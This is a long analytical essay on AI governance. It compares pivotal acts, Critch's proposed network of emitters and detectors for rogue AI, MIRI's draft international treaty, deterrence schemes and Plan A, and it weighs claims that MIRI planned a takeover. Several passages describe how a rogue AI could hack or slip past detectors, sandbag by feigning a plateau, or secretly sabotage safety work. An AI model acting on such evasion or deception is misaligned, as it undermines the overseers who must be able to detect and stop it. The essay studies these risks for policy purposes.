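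Yudkowsky's questions are good, though they assume a dictatorship that Critch never proposed. If each state controls the emitters on its own soil, no single body controls the enforcers. But each government then decides whether its own favourite AI project is rogue, and a government that hopes to win the race has a strong reason to decide that it isn't. The participants could instead let an outside body trigger the emitters. That body could then disable any country's computers, which is the power Critch wanted to keep out of one actor's hands.

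A country that refuses to take part is a problem for either arrangement. The participants could leave it alone, cut off its supply of chips or attack it. Leaving it alone is tolerable only if a dangerous AI needs more computing power than the country has, and that becomes less likely as algorithms improve. Many states acting together have a better claim to use force than one company, especially if they have agreed in advance on when to use it. But they would still be using force on people who never agreed to it.

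One reader trying to summarise the exchange wondered whether every workable route to a pivotal outcome has to include something outside the Overton window. If so, a pivotal process would still include the frightening parts of a pivotal act, and would change only who decides on them and how many others have to agree.

### The detector

The emitters are useless without a detector that can tell a rogue AI from ordinary software. A long discussion under the June essay is about whether anyone could build one without a rogue AI breaking into it.

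An engineer with a career in hardware and software systems thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated one difficulty when he mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that reads the same part of a memory chip so often that neighbouring bits flip. The engineer explained that an attacker has to know the exact hardware and software and run code on the target without interruption for minutes to days. The engineer knew of no criminal or spy who had used Rowhammer in the eight years since researchers discovered it. Even without a superhuman AI, simple machines can already be close to unhackable if their code sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, they accept only a few kinds of message, and three separate computers vote on every result.

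A detector can't be that simple, because it has to read whatever the suspect sends. To limit the damage, the engineer sketched a design in which many cheap computers inspect the traffic. If one finds something suspicious, it can send a central supervisor only a short encrypted alert in a fixed format, so a hacker who captures that computer can send false alerts but not instructions. Each computer also sends a regular signal, perhaps a hundred times a second, so the supervisor can detect a crash. People review every alert before anything fires.

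The engineer did not think this was enough. A hacked computer could keep sending its regular signal while it ignored the rogue AI. Even without hacking, the detector might fail to recognise a rogue AI, and the engineer doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour. Another participant set out four possibilities. An imprecise detector shuts down everybody's computers if it is quick to fire and lets the rogue AI through if it is slow to fire. A precise detector must be perfect from the start if nobody updates it. If engineers keep updating it, every update gives an attacker another way in, including through the engineers themselves.

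False alarms would be a serious political problem even with a very good detector. If the network checked 100,000 computing sites once an hour and gave one false alarm per million checks, it would give two or three false alarms a day. The engineer believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still depend on explosives, so firing one would be much like launching a missile. If the detector is in the United States and the suspected AI is in China or Russia, somebody has to decide whether to fire such a weapon into another country.

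Spreading the work helps with some of this. Different countries could run different detectors, so that one bad update would not make them all fail, and a false alarm in France would endanger only computers in France. But a rogue AI needs only one country with a poor detector. It might also look like an ordinary AI project at first, and move to hardened computers before anyone raised an alarm.

### Links in a chain or layers of defence

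Bensinger, who wanted researchers free to discuss pivotal acts openly, gave four reasons for not limiting the search to processes. He guessed that people would need something local and sudden, more like an act, even if it was much milder than melting GPUs. He thought the problem was already so hard that nobody should rule out options in advance. He worried that looking for a process would lead people to make overcomplicated plans, in which the extra steps and actors obscured the part meant to save the world, along with its flaws. And he feared that committees would slow down or ruin projects that might otherwise succeed. He would still choose a process if the search showed that one was most likely to work.

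The last two objections depend on Bensinger's distinction between preventing a project from causing harm and preventing harm to the world. Red tape can make an AGI project harmless by making it too slow to matter. Bensinger favours slowing the whole field down now, but he opposes slowing a careful group that is already aligning and deploying an AGI. He expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years after someone works out how to build one, unless a pivotal act or process comes first, and he expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones. On those assumptions, any unnecessary step takes time that the careful group needs for alignment.

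This is a strong objection to making thirty governments approve each decision of a single AGI project. It is weaker against Critch's example, because states and companies could start securing networks and installing emitters before anyone has an AGI, without holding up the careful project.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, gave the main reply, which draws a comparison with nuclear power stations and their many layers of defence. Kulveit grants that heroic acts can matter too. A police team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everybody and shutting the reactor down safely, but no engineer would make that the main safety plan.

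Every part of Bensinger's machine has to work, while Kulveit's power station has layers that can each stop a failure. If a plan has ten steps that all have to work, and each has a 90% chance, the plan has only a 35% chance of working (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If ten independent layers each stop half of all failures, only about one failure in a thousand gets through (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Adding actors therefore hurts a plan when each one adds a step that has to succeed, and helps when each adds another chance to catch a mistake.

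The immune system contains both chains and layers. Detection, the decision to fire and the emitter form a chain because all three have to work. Separate detectors run by separate countries are layers, but the arithmetic for layers assumes that they fail independently. Unlike a radiation leak, a clever AI would look for one weakness that all the detectors shared.

To show how small changes can add up, Kulveit gave the example of a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If it works and persuades a fifth of the remaining developers each year, about a third will still not take safety seriously after five years, and about a tenth after ten. Arbital's definition would probably exclude any single year of this process, even though the process as a whole would change the field.

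If any careless project can end the world, a process that reaches nine developers in ten mostly delays the catastrophe, because the remaining tenth could still cause it. Kulveit proposes looking for forces that push everyone in the same direction, such as profit, professional culture or useful theory. As AI becomes more powerful, companies may want alignment because a system that does what its users intend is a better product. Kulveit does not claim that this commercial pressure would be sufficient. An AI that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave would sell just as well as an aligned one, so the pressure would be weakest in that case.

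### Whether there will be time in between

Kulveit thinks this disagreement comes from a deeper one about whether AI will improve continuously or in a sudden jump. *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) points out that a very steep curve looks like a vertical step from a distance but has points in between. If AI improves along a steep curve, there will be systems that are somewhat better than people in some field but bad at planning how to kill everyone, and systems that try to deceive their developers and do it badly. Developers could test for deception throughout training, watch the scores rise and stop in time. If AI improved in a single jump instead, the tests would show nothing until it was too late.

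A pivotal process needs AI systems that fall between weak and strong. Legislators and companies that act separately must each be persuaded, and a system that lies badly is much better evidence than an argument that some system might lie well. Kulveit suspects that people who assume one sudden jump soon assume others, until they see every AI as either weak or strong and every act as either weak or pivotal. On that view, gradual measures seem pointless almost by definition.

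A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* described a scenario in which somebody invents a learning algorithm that reaches the level of a preschooler in its first 24 hours of training and superintelligence in the next 24. This progress is continuous, but nobody outside the building could do anything useful in the meantime. Kulveit answered that the developers could still stop at about human level if they were watching closely, perhaps because an earlier, smaller disaster had frightened them. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at that level.

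The commenter thought the two-day version was unrealistic and a year or two more likely. The commenter expected people to waste that time, because hard safety problems would take longer to solve and competition would rule out a pause. The same would not be true of thirty years. For a pivotal process, then, whether progress is discontinuous matters less than whether it is too fast for institutions to respond. Two years might be enough for a company to change its testing, but a network of emitters in dozens of countries would probably take much longer to set up.

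Bensinger denied that he generally expects sudden jumps. He argued that AGI is an invention, and that inventions start working at particular times. Like Yudkowsky, he also expects abilities to come in bundles, since people can do both chemistry and physics without special brain machinery for either. Kulveit replied that Bensinger's views on several separate matters all involved sudden changes, which suggested that one underlying intuition was influencing which arguments he accepted. Bensinger thought a simpler explanation was that one view followed from another, because if AGI suddenly becomes very dangerous, people will have to act fast.

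Bensinger's explanation is coherent, and a shared intuition would not make his arguments wrong. But the AI models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 are good examples of the intermediate systems Kulveit expected. They are much weaker evidence about later progress, which could still be too fast for governments to keep up with.

Kulveit adds that continuity does not solve alignment and makes some problems harder. People might align each human-level system almost perfectly, with no dictator at any stage, and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

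### Defence by many AIs

In the discussion of *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit suggested that humanity might try to preserve the present situation, in which no single AI can kill everyone, as AI improves. Kulveit preferred this to creating a sovereign AI that could kill everyone and trusting it to be nice, at least until people understand alignment much better. Economies can grow enormously without anybody owning everything, and perhaps AI can too.

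The commenter with the two-day scenario listed what this would take. Before an out-of-control AI could use such weapons, people with AI assistance would have to build defences against hostile nanomachines. They would also need defences against plagues, against attacks on the power grid, against tricks that start a nuclear war, and against whatever nobody has thought of. The commenter doubted that they would manage all of these, for several reasons:

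- Some defences may be technically harder than the attacks.
- Some need worldwide cooperation and money spent early on threats that still seem uncertain.
- Defenders have to respect laws and public opinion, and an out-of-control AI does not.
- Defenders can't fully trust their own AIs. To protect nuclear weapons from hacking, they might have to give an AI the source code of the weapons' computers, which the commenter could not imagine a military doing.

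The commenter thought a single failure need not be fatal, except perhaps with nanomachines, but two or three together could be. The third and fourth reasons are awkward for Critch, because the restraint that makes a process legitimate also slows it down. A defender who could ignore property and borders would protect people faster, but would look much more like someone carrying out a pivotal act.

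In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (October 2022), alignment researcher Steven Byrnes assumes that careful people already know how to keep an AGI under control, and considers what would protect everyone from less careful people. He doubts that well-behaved AGIs in ordinary hands would be enough. If he is right, a process that spreads good AI widely must also keep careless people from building dangerous systems, which again raises Yudkowsky's questions about monitoring and enforcement.

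The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *AI for AI safety*, from March 2025. Carlsmith wants people to use AI labour to improve safety research, risk evaluation, and society's ability to hold back AI development when it becomes too dangerous. Each improvement makes it safer to use somewhat stronger AI, which can then help with the next improvement. The plan depends on a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is good enough to help a lot but still unable to overpower people who take precautions.

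This resembles the search for a weak pivotal act, but an AI in Carlsmith's sweet spot only has to help people reach the next step safely, whereas a weak pivotal act would have to end the danger in one step. The AI can also be dangerous in principle, as long as its developers can contain it with precautions. Carlsmith recognises that the sweet spot might not exist, because AIs able to help enough might already be able to take over. This is close to Yudkowsky's reason for rejecting weak pivotal acts. Carlsmith also recognises that AIs might secretly do bad work on safety while doing good work elsewhere.

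Carlsmith's plan spreads the work over many AIs and many tasks, but that isn't enough to make it a process in Critch's sense. A single company could run a million AI researchers on its own computers, publish nothing and decide alone when to stop. The plan becomes a process if other companies get the safety results, outsiders can check the evaluations, and someone other than the developer can call for a halt.

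### A scale of technical and political ability

The reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* who described a trade-off between technical and political ability provided a way to compare all these plans.

| Plan | Technical ability needed | Political ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the world's chips by surprise | Extreme: an aligned AGI that can beat every defender | Very little beforehand |
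| Immune system imposed by one company | Very high | Little beforehand, a great deal once governments notice |
| AI labour for safety, shared among developers | High: useful AI that its developers can contain | Moderate, and high if everyone has to slow down |
| Immune system built by many states | High for the detector, modest for the rest | Very high |
| Worldwide ban on AGI | Modest: mainly ways to monitor chips | Extreme |

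The same reader argued that a dangerous AI should be as weak as possible while still doing its job, much as a phone app should have only the permissions it needs. For instance, removing computer code from a language model's training data would be worthwhile if the model did not need to write programs. The reader thought that every alignment method would fail on a powerful enough AI, but that a better method might make a somewhat stronger AI safe to use. Political help therefore has a technical benefit, because if states secure their own networks and guard their own data centres, nobody has to align an AI strong enough to do so against their will.

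Critch connected the trade-off to his own view that technical ability is more useful to actors who try to do the most good on their own, and political ability to those who respect other people's boundaries and consent. That is often true, but in the reader's example of unlimited political ability, Xi Jinping cures ageing, leads the Chinese Communist Party to take over the world and becomes "God-Emperor of Man", all without AGI or anyone's consent. Moving down the table reduces the risk of a misaligned AGI, but it does not guarantee that power will be shared.

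What is politically possible can also change quickly. The reader thought that a shock such as COVID may change politicians' priorities even though it does not make them cleverer. Somebody who had already met everyone at the American drug regulator, built vaccine factories and designed emergency trials would have found it much easier to get rapid approval when the pandemic came. Supporters of a pivotal process could similarly test detectors on ordinary malware, work out who would review an alarm, and draft the rules for crossing a border before an AI accident makes governments want all three within a week.

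## International bans and who holds the power to enforce them

When Critch proposed a worldwide network for shutting down rogue AI, Yudkowsky asked who would operate it and what would happen to countries that refused. MIRI now faces similar questions because it wants governments to stop the race by agreement. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, and accepted that enforcing it might mean bombing a data centre. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research.

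In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, will cause human extinction if anybody builds it "using anything remotely like current techniques". They want an international authority to monitor all large collections of AI chips, and suggest that the most anyone could have without monitoring might be as low as eight of the best 2024 chips. They would not exempt careful companies, because their argument applies to every builder.

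An international ban is a large change from *AGI Ruin*, in which the first group with an aligned AGI had to stop the others. A ban needs no AGI, so nobody would hold the almost unlimited power that an AGI's owners would have. But the inspectors and the governments and armies behind them would still have power.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), four members of MIRI's staff, drafted a treaty of fifteen articles that could hold back ASI for decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

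### What the draft limits

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain one with more than 10²³ operations.

Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could break the main limit only very slowly.

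Under any limit on chips, enforcers would have to control smaller and smaller computers as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a job that once needed sixteen chips would need about a fifteenth of a chip. The MIRI team considers monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so the draft bans research into more efficient training methods and AI chips.

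The research ban spares the public this monitoring but subjects researchers at the leading AI companies to considerable scrutiny. The team estimates that there are about 5,000 of them. American and Chinese officials could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In a footnote, the team suggests that countries consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity. Officials would also decide which research to forbid, and could change those rules later.

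A ban that starts late would require more intrusive enforcement. The draft leaves people fairly free to run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of ASI by much. Once a model can do that, enforcers have to check what people ask it to do as well as what they train. The mathematical results of 2026 already make it harder to assume that running a finished model is harmless.

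### Who decides, and what happens to a country that refuses

An executive council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, and other countries might gain seats through negotiation. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates inspections, and either member could overrule that body. In an emergency the head could change the limits alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other signatories could suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. The council's own amendments would bind everyone as soon as its members agreed.

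If a Brazilian university wanted to train a Portuguese language model with 10²³ operations, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be in the building. Both would have to approve the run in writing, but Brazil would have no such say over a run in California.

A country that suspected a secret project elsewhere could request a surprise inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only if the whole council approved, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Each of the two would therefore also run its own intelligence effort, with access to all of the technical body's information. Signatories would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures protect the two great powers from each other fairly well, but a small country with few spies would mostly have to trust what those powers told it.

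Countries that stayed out of the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment for making them. If any country, signatory or not, seemed to be working towards ASI, the others would normally begin with trade sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. If these failed, or there was no time for them, any signatory with credible evidence could act on its own by hacking the project to sabotage it, or by seizing or bombing the chips.

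The draft attaches conditions to such attacks. The attacker has to explain its reasons publicly, may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and must stop once the danger is over. In return, the other signatories promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

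Scher and colleagues argue that states already take such action when they feel threatened, and that written rules make it harder to abuse. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The rules might well restrain an attacker that cares about its reputation. But the treaty would also give an attacker a promise that most of the world won't punish it, which a government planning a strike can't count on today. Only a few signatories would have the means to use the right to attack that the treaty would give to all of them.

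The treaty has no expiry date. Its drafters suggest lifting the ban when alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods work on ASI, and there is a single, globally monitored project to build it. Changing the treaty requires the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban going after everyone else thought it had served its purpose. If the treaty had a fixed expiry date, either country could instead end the ban by refusing to renew it.

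A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would still face attack if it tried to build ASI. Only the United States or China would be strong enough to keep its chips after leaving. If the ban ended as planned, whoever controlled the worldwide project would have the power that a ban is supposed to prevent anyone from having. Scher and colleagues list concentration of power among the problems to solve during the ban, but don't propose a solution.

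### Whether a ban is a pivotal act

Some supporters call an international ban a pivotal act. One of them argued on LessWrong that pivotal acts are not inherently unilateral, and that an ordinary moratorium counts if it helps enough. An opponent reserved the term for enforcement with superhuman tools. They considered such enforcement unilateral even if a government carried it out, because most of the people who now influence the world's future would not expect it.

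Arbital's definition of a pivotal act requires only a large and lasting effect, so the supporter is right as long as the ban lasts until people can build ASI safely. Under this definition, a pivotal act can also be a pivotal process.

Whether MIRI's draft describes a process in Critch's sense depends on the country. Each signatory would pass its own laws and police its own companies, and the proposal is to get there in stages, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information. The United States and China could change the result by refusing to take part, but if Brazil refused, it would lose access to chips and the ban would go ahead. For Brazil, the treaty would be much like an act by two very powerful actors, though it would be negotiated in public and backed by far less power than an AGI would give.

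### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to restrain AI projects without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. The paper calls this approach Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, by hacking or perhaps by striking its data centres.

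Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a company preparing a pivotal act against everyone else would be an obvious target for sabotage. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a follow-up post, says that a controlled superintelligence might give its owner a "strategic monopoly on power". MAIM is meant to keep any state from getting one, and it spreads power among rivals without a council or a new bureaucracy.

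But each government would judge for itself when a rival had gone too far. It could wreck a competitor's profitable AI industry and call this self-defence, with no inspectors to establish the facts and nobody to review the decision. The main restraint would be fear of retaliation, which wouldn't protect countries that can't retaliate. Rivals would also have little reason to intervene if a government used AI only to control its own citizens.

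Deterrence also works poorly against terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep large amounts of computing power away from terrorists and rogue states. The existing powers would then decide which states count as rogue, much as the United States and China would under MIRI's draft.

The two schemes overlap in another way. MIRI's draft gathers chips into a few known buildings, and Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that other countries could easily disable them there. A treaty adds limits that everyone knows in advance and a series of milder steps before an attack. This is a considerable improvement, because a government that knows the limits can avoid crossing them by accident.

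### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a third design on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, describes the deal, in which both countries move their AI chips into data centres that the other can audit. Companies keep training better models, up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a government secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries follow the rules as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and in return get access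 to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

MIRI's draft would prevent anyone from having very powerful AI, whereas Plan A would let several companies and countries have it at about the same time. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that data centres training frontier models would publish their methods under Plan A, and that no single project could build an overwhelming lead. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would check the results. Plan A does more than MIRI's draft to stop one group from gaining AI that nobody else can match, but the two governments would still set the ceiling and could set it to suit themselves.

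*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, warns that if the deal broke down, the chips added since it began would make the race faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has far more to lose from this than someone who already puts it at 99%. The planners propose destroying the added chips if the deal fails, for instance with kill switches that each side holds over the other's data centres.

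Kill switches would discourage a race, but they would also be powerful weapons. In the scenario, AI produces economic growth of more than 100% a year, so switching off a country's data centres would cripple its economy. A government could threaten to do this in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. The other side could make the same threat, so fear of retaliation is again the protection against abuse.

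The planners also suggest putting data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. China might build in Canada, for example. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this because Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz does not think this problem is especially hard if the economics work out. Even so, the host country would become a missile target without having a real vote.

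In the scenario, governments give AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons by about 2040, if people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Elected leaders and the Chinese leadership still make everyday policy, but an AI could refuse to help with a coup. This arrangement offers a stronger check on human tyrants than any of the other designs. But, as with a sovereign AI, it would be extremely hard to reverse if the AIs turned out to be misaligned.

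The planners chose a fairly short delay partly to avoid giving governments too much power. According to Astral Codex Ten, completely stopping progress in chips and algorithms "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". Soares prefers a full shutdown because he expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. A longer ban would give officials more control over research and computers for longer, but it would also delay handing power to the AIs.

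### Comparing the enforcers

| Design | Who decides | Who could abuse the power | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, by consensus | Either country, by attacking a weaker one; both together, by changing the rules | Each other's veto, limits on attacks, and a review afterwards |
| MAIM | Each state for itself | Any state able to sabotage another | Fear of retaliation |
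| Plan A | The United States and China, jointly | Either country, by threatening the other's data centres; both together, through the ceiling | Mutual audits, published research, and kill switches on both sides |

The best argument for a ban on grounds of power is that the alternative might concentrate power even more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if a private company built an aligned ASI under present conditions, between one and ten people would control it. Even a treaty run by two governments would divide power better. The United States and China distrust each other, so each would have a strong reason to expose cheating by the other. Other countries would at least know the rules, and most would have agreed to them.

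Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse lists of researchers, monitoring of training and central control of chips. They recommend narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Mowshowitz answers the complaint that controls on computing amount to a dictatorship by saying that people often have to accept real drawbacks to deal with big problems, and that Plan A is carefully designed to keep the restrictions small. That is a fair reply to the claim that any control is tyranny, but it doesn't settle whether the powers would stay narrow. Officials would have an obvious excuse to widen them whenever someone found a more efficient way to train AI.

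The vetoes do little when Washington and Beijing want the same thing. Both governments might like to keep other countries behind in AI, and both might find the new surveillance useful at home. Arbital's rule that programmers and overseers must both approve an AGI's task has the same weakness. Under MIRI's draft, foreign inspectors might get less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, so the agencies best placed to misuse AI could face the lightest inspections. American courts and voters might restrain their government, but Chinese citizens would have far fewer ways to restrain theirs.

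A ban also becomes harder to enforce as alignment improves. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a co-author of the draft treaty, points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned ASI would kill its owner too. Leaders who believe this have no reason to cheat, so the treaty would need little enforcement. But once a government thinks it can control an ASI, it has much to gain by building one in secret. The enforcers might therefore need the most power shortly before the ban was due to end.

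Adding members to the council would protect smaller countries, and MIRI's draft allows for this. It starts with two members because a small council can respond quickly. If each member had a 5% chance of blocking a necessary inspection, independently of the others, a council of two would fail to approve it about 10% of the time and a council of twenty about 64% of the time. Majority voting would avoid most of these failures, but the United States and China would probably never accept a rule that let other countries order an inspection of their military computers.

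## Whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute planned to take power

MIRI now wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, but for most of its history it expected somebody to end the danger by building an AI. Critics have accused it of planning to use such an AI to take over the world. Some mean that MIRI intended to take power itself. Others mean that it advised whoever built AGI to take power, or that its strategy would have put enormous power in a few hands whatever the motives. People often answer one of these accusations with evidence about another.

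### What MIRI planned to build

When MIRI began in 2000, its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Its founders wanted to build it as fast as possible because they assumed that an AI more intelligent than people would also be more moral. They gave up that assumption by about 2003 and turned to alignment, but they still meant to build the AI. In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said he was supposed to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". His central reasoning was "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us", though he also mentioned other aims, such as getting more people to work on the problem.

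The plan became more conditional in 2013, when MIRI rewrote its bylaws. Its new purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, described the wording as a compromise between himself and Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI would never have to build a Friendly AI, but thought he had to stay open to it. In a conversation about strategy that year, Yudkowsky said that the work did not have to happen at MIRI. But he had never had much hope of taking research results to some random AGI project thirty years later, and he expected the builders to be people who showed what he considered a reasonable level of concern.

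Eli Tyre, commenting under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, believes that MIRI deliberately changed its target around 2016, though he is unsure of the date. Instead of a sovereign AI, it would design a minimal AI for science and engineering that could stabilise the world. A team, probably of uploaded researchers, could then solve the rest of the problem. MIRI published a plan along these lines in November 2017, reasoning backwards from a "stable period" in which humanity could think carefully about its future:

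1. To reach a stable period, people first have to end the "acute risk period", during which AGI could cause extinction.
2. This will probably take some new technology, which people would develop with the help of task AGIs.
3. Somebody therefore has to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities needed to end the acute risk period.
4. The builder has to be a "strategically adequate" project, which keeps its research closed, understands how its system works and is committed to the common good.

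*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* lists standards for AGI projects, including "trustworthy command". The minimum level of this standard, called "token", requires keeping practical and legal power away from people who oppose the idea of aligning AGI or who want an AGI in every household. One example of an unsuitable commander is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, because he expects AGI to be friendly automatically and might object to any attempt to align it. Another is Elon Musk, who in December 2015 apparently wanted to open-source superhumanly capable AI. Anyone who thinks alignment is hard has reason to worry about such views. But the token level concerns only what the people in charge believe about AI, so a project could meet it without answering to anyone outside.

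These documents leave little doubt that MIRI once planned to build the decisive AI itself. They don't show that anyone there wanted to rule the world with it, since the builders of a sovereign AI would have given up control at launch. But the builders would have launched it without asking anyone, which can reasonably be called taking power, although it is very different from wanting to govern.

People also disagree about how much these early plans reveal about MIRI's later intentions. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared inferring those intentions from MIRI's earliest writings to predicting what presidents will do from their high-school essays. He thought Yudkowsky would make public commitments about what an AGI would do, which would prevent its builders from simply taking over. Another commenter thought MIRI had changed its mind about what was feasible but never about the goal. As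 far as this commenter knew, MIRI had never said that launching such an AI unilaterally would be wrong even if it worked. The commenter expected MIRI's leaders to switch on a sovereign AI if they somehow had one that they could verify was aligned.

Both could be right, since public commitments might stop the builders from using the AI for themselves without giving the rest of the world a say in whether they launched it.

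### How Wei Dai's wording changed

Wei Dai had argued against MIRI's plan since 2004 and did so again in late 2025 in the post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Its first version described the plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world in service of reducing x-risks", meaning risks of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Habryka objected that this had not been MIRI's plan during the years he had known the organisation. Wei Dai withdrew the post to look for more evidence, then republished it with the wording "MIRI's circa 2013 plan, to build a world-altering Friendly AI". A footnote gives the old wording and credits discussion with Habryka and Jessica Taylor for the change, but does not say when the change was made.

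The revision removed the mention of a takeover and added a date. Wei Dai explained that the old debate was about a sovereign AI and took place more than twelve years earlier, before Habryka's time with MIRI. The new wording is more accurate because it describes what MIRI hoped to build without implying that its staff wanted to run the world.

Wei Dai's objections to the plan hardly depend on the wording. If the plan had worked, a small group would at some point have held the power to alter or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical constraints. Wei Dai would make the same complaint about any similar group.

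One reader replied that if MIRI had really solved alignment, checked everything several times and gone through a "sane and moral process to work out governance", they would probably want MIRI to go ahead. Wei Dai asked whether anyone had written down such a process, and thought it implausible for a plan that relied on speed and secrecy. The trustworthy-command standard is a partial answer, because it specifies who should not be in charge, but it doesn't provide a procedure for deciding what those in charge may do.

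Steven Byrnes, partly playing devil's advocate, defended MIRI's plan as very bad but better than every alternative. He thought somebody would eventually build superintelligence whatever MIRI did. He argued that even a democratic project, such as a CERN for AI, would almost certainly put a few key people in a position to grab world-altering power, and would still expose the world to a danger that most people had not accepted.

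Wei Dai preferred to delay AI, produce more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection, and leave alignment to them once they had grown up. Byrnes pointed out that most existing geniuses don't work on alignment, and that more of them would probably also speed up dangerous AI. His doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't address Wei Dai's complaint about trust, because people can accept that every option is bad and still object to a small group choosing one for them.

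### Advising a takeover and planning one

Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembered their plan as making technical progress on alignment, creating a large public field that could help, and improving the judgement of the people who would make the most important decisions. Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017 according to *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, asked where task AGI and pivotal acts fitted into that plan. She thought MIRI had "at the very least" advised others to think seriously about using aligned AI to take over the world, on the grounds that the world was otherwise doomed.

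Taylor recalled discussions inside MIRI of possible pivotal acts, such as melting all GPUs, and of scenarios in which an AI helped with uploading or nanotechnology. She had suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, and was told it had to be much bigger than that "to fix the game board". Her colleagues also doubted that weak nanotechnology would be enough, because they thought a pivotal act required an aligned task AGI. Her account fits Arbital's definition and Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo in 2021.

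Habryka replied that none of this sounded like taking over the world, and asked whether Taylor meant that MIRI had planned to do so. She said she had not claimed that. She thought MIRI had encouraged pivotal acts in general, and that it was unclear to what extent MIRI hoped to carry one out itself, partly because outsiders could not tell how much influence it believed it had. Habryka could not confidently rule out that MIRI had also meant to build such a system, but he thought it fairly unlikely and objected to people calling it common knowledge.

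By the end, they disagreed less about what had happened at MIRI than about what to call it. Habryka sees a "huge enormous gulf" between trying to take over the world and advising people who will build extremely powerful AI anyway on what to do with it. He wanted those people to have as much legitimacy as possible. He argued elsewhere that someone who asks the American government to stop dangerous AI projects gains almost no power if it agrees, and that someone who gives an AI company the same advice does not end up in charge of the company.

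This is a good reply to anyone who suspects MIRI's staff of personal ambition, but it is less help to the people who would live under the result. A government whose computers an AI company had destroyed would not much care who had suggested it. In the earlier discussion with Habryka, one commenter said that any plan to use AI to stop everyone else from building more dangerous AI is "incredibly power-grabbing by normal standards". A private group that tried it would start with what amounts to terrorism, and might soon have to move on to insurrection because its own government would try to seize the system. The commenter granted that being able to enforce your will against every government falls short of taking over the world, but only slightly.

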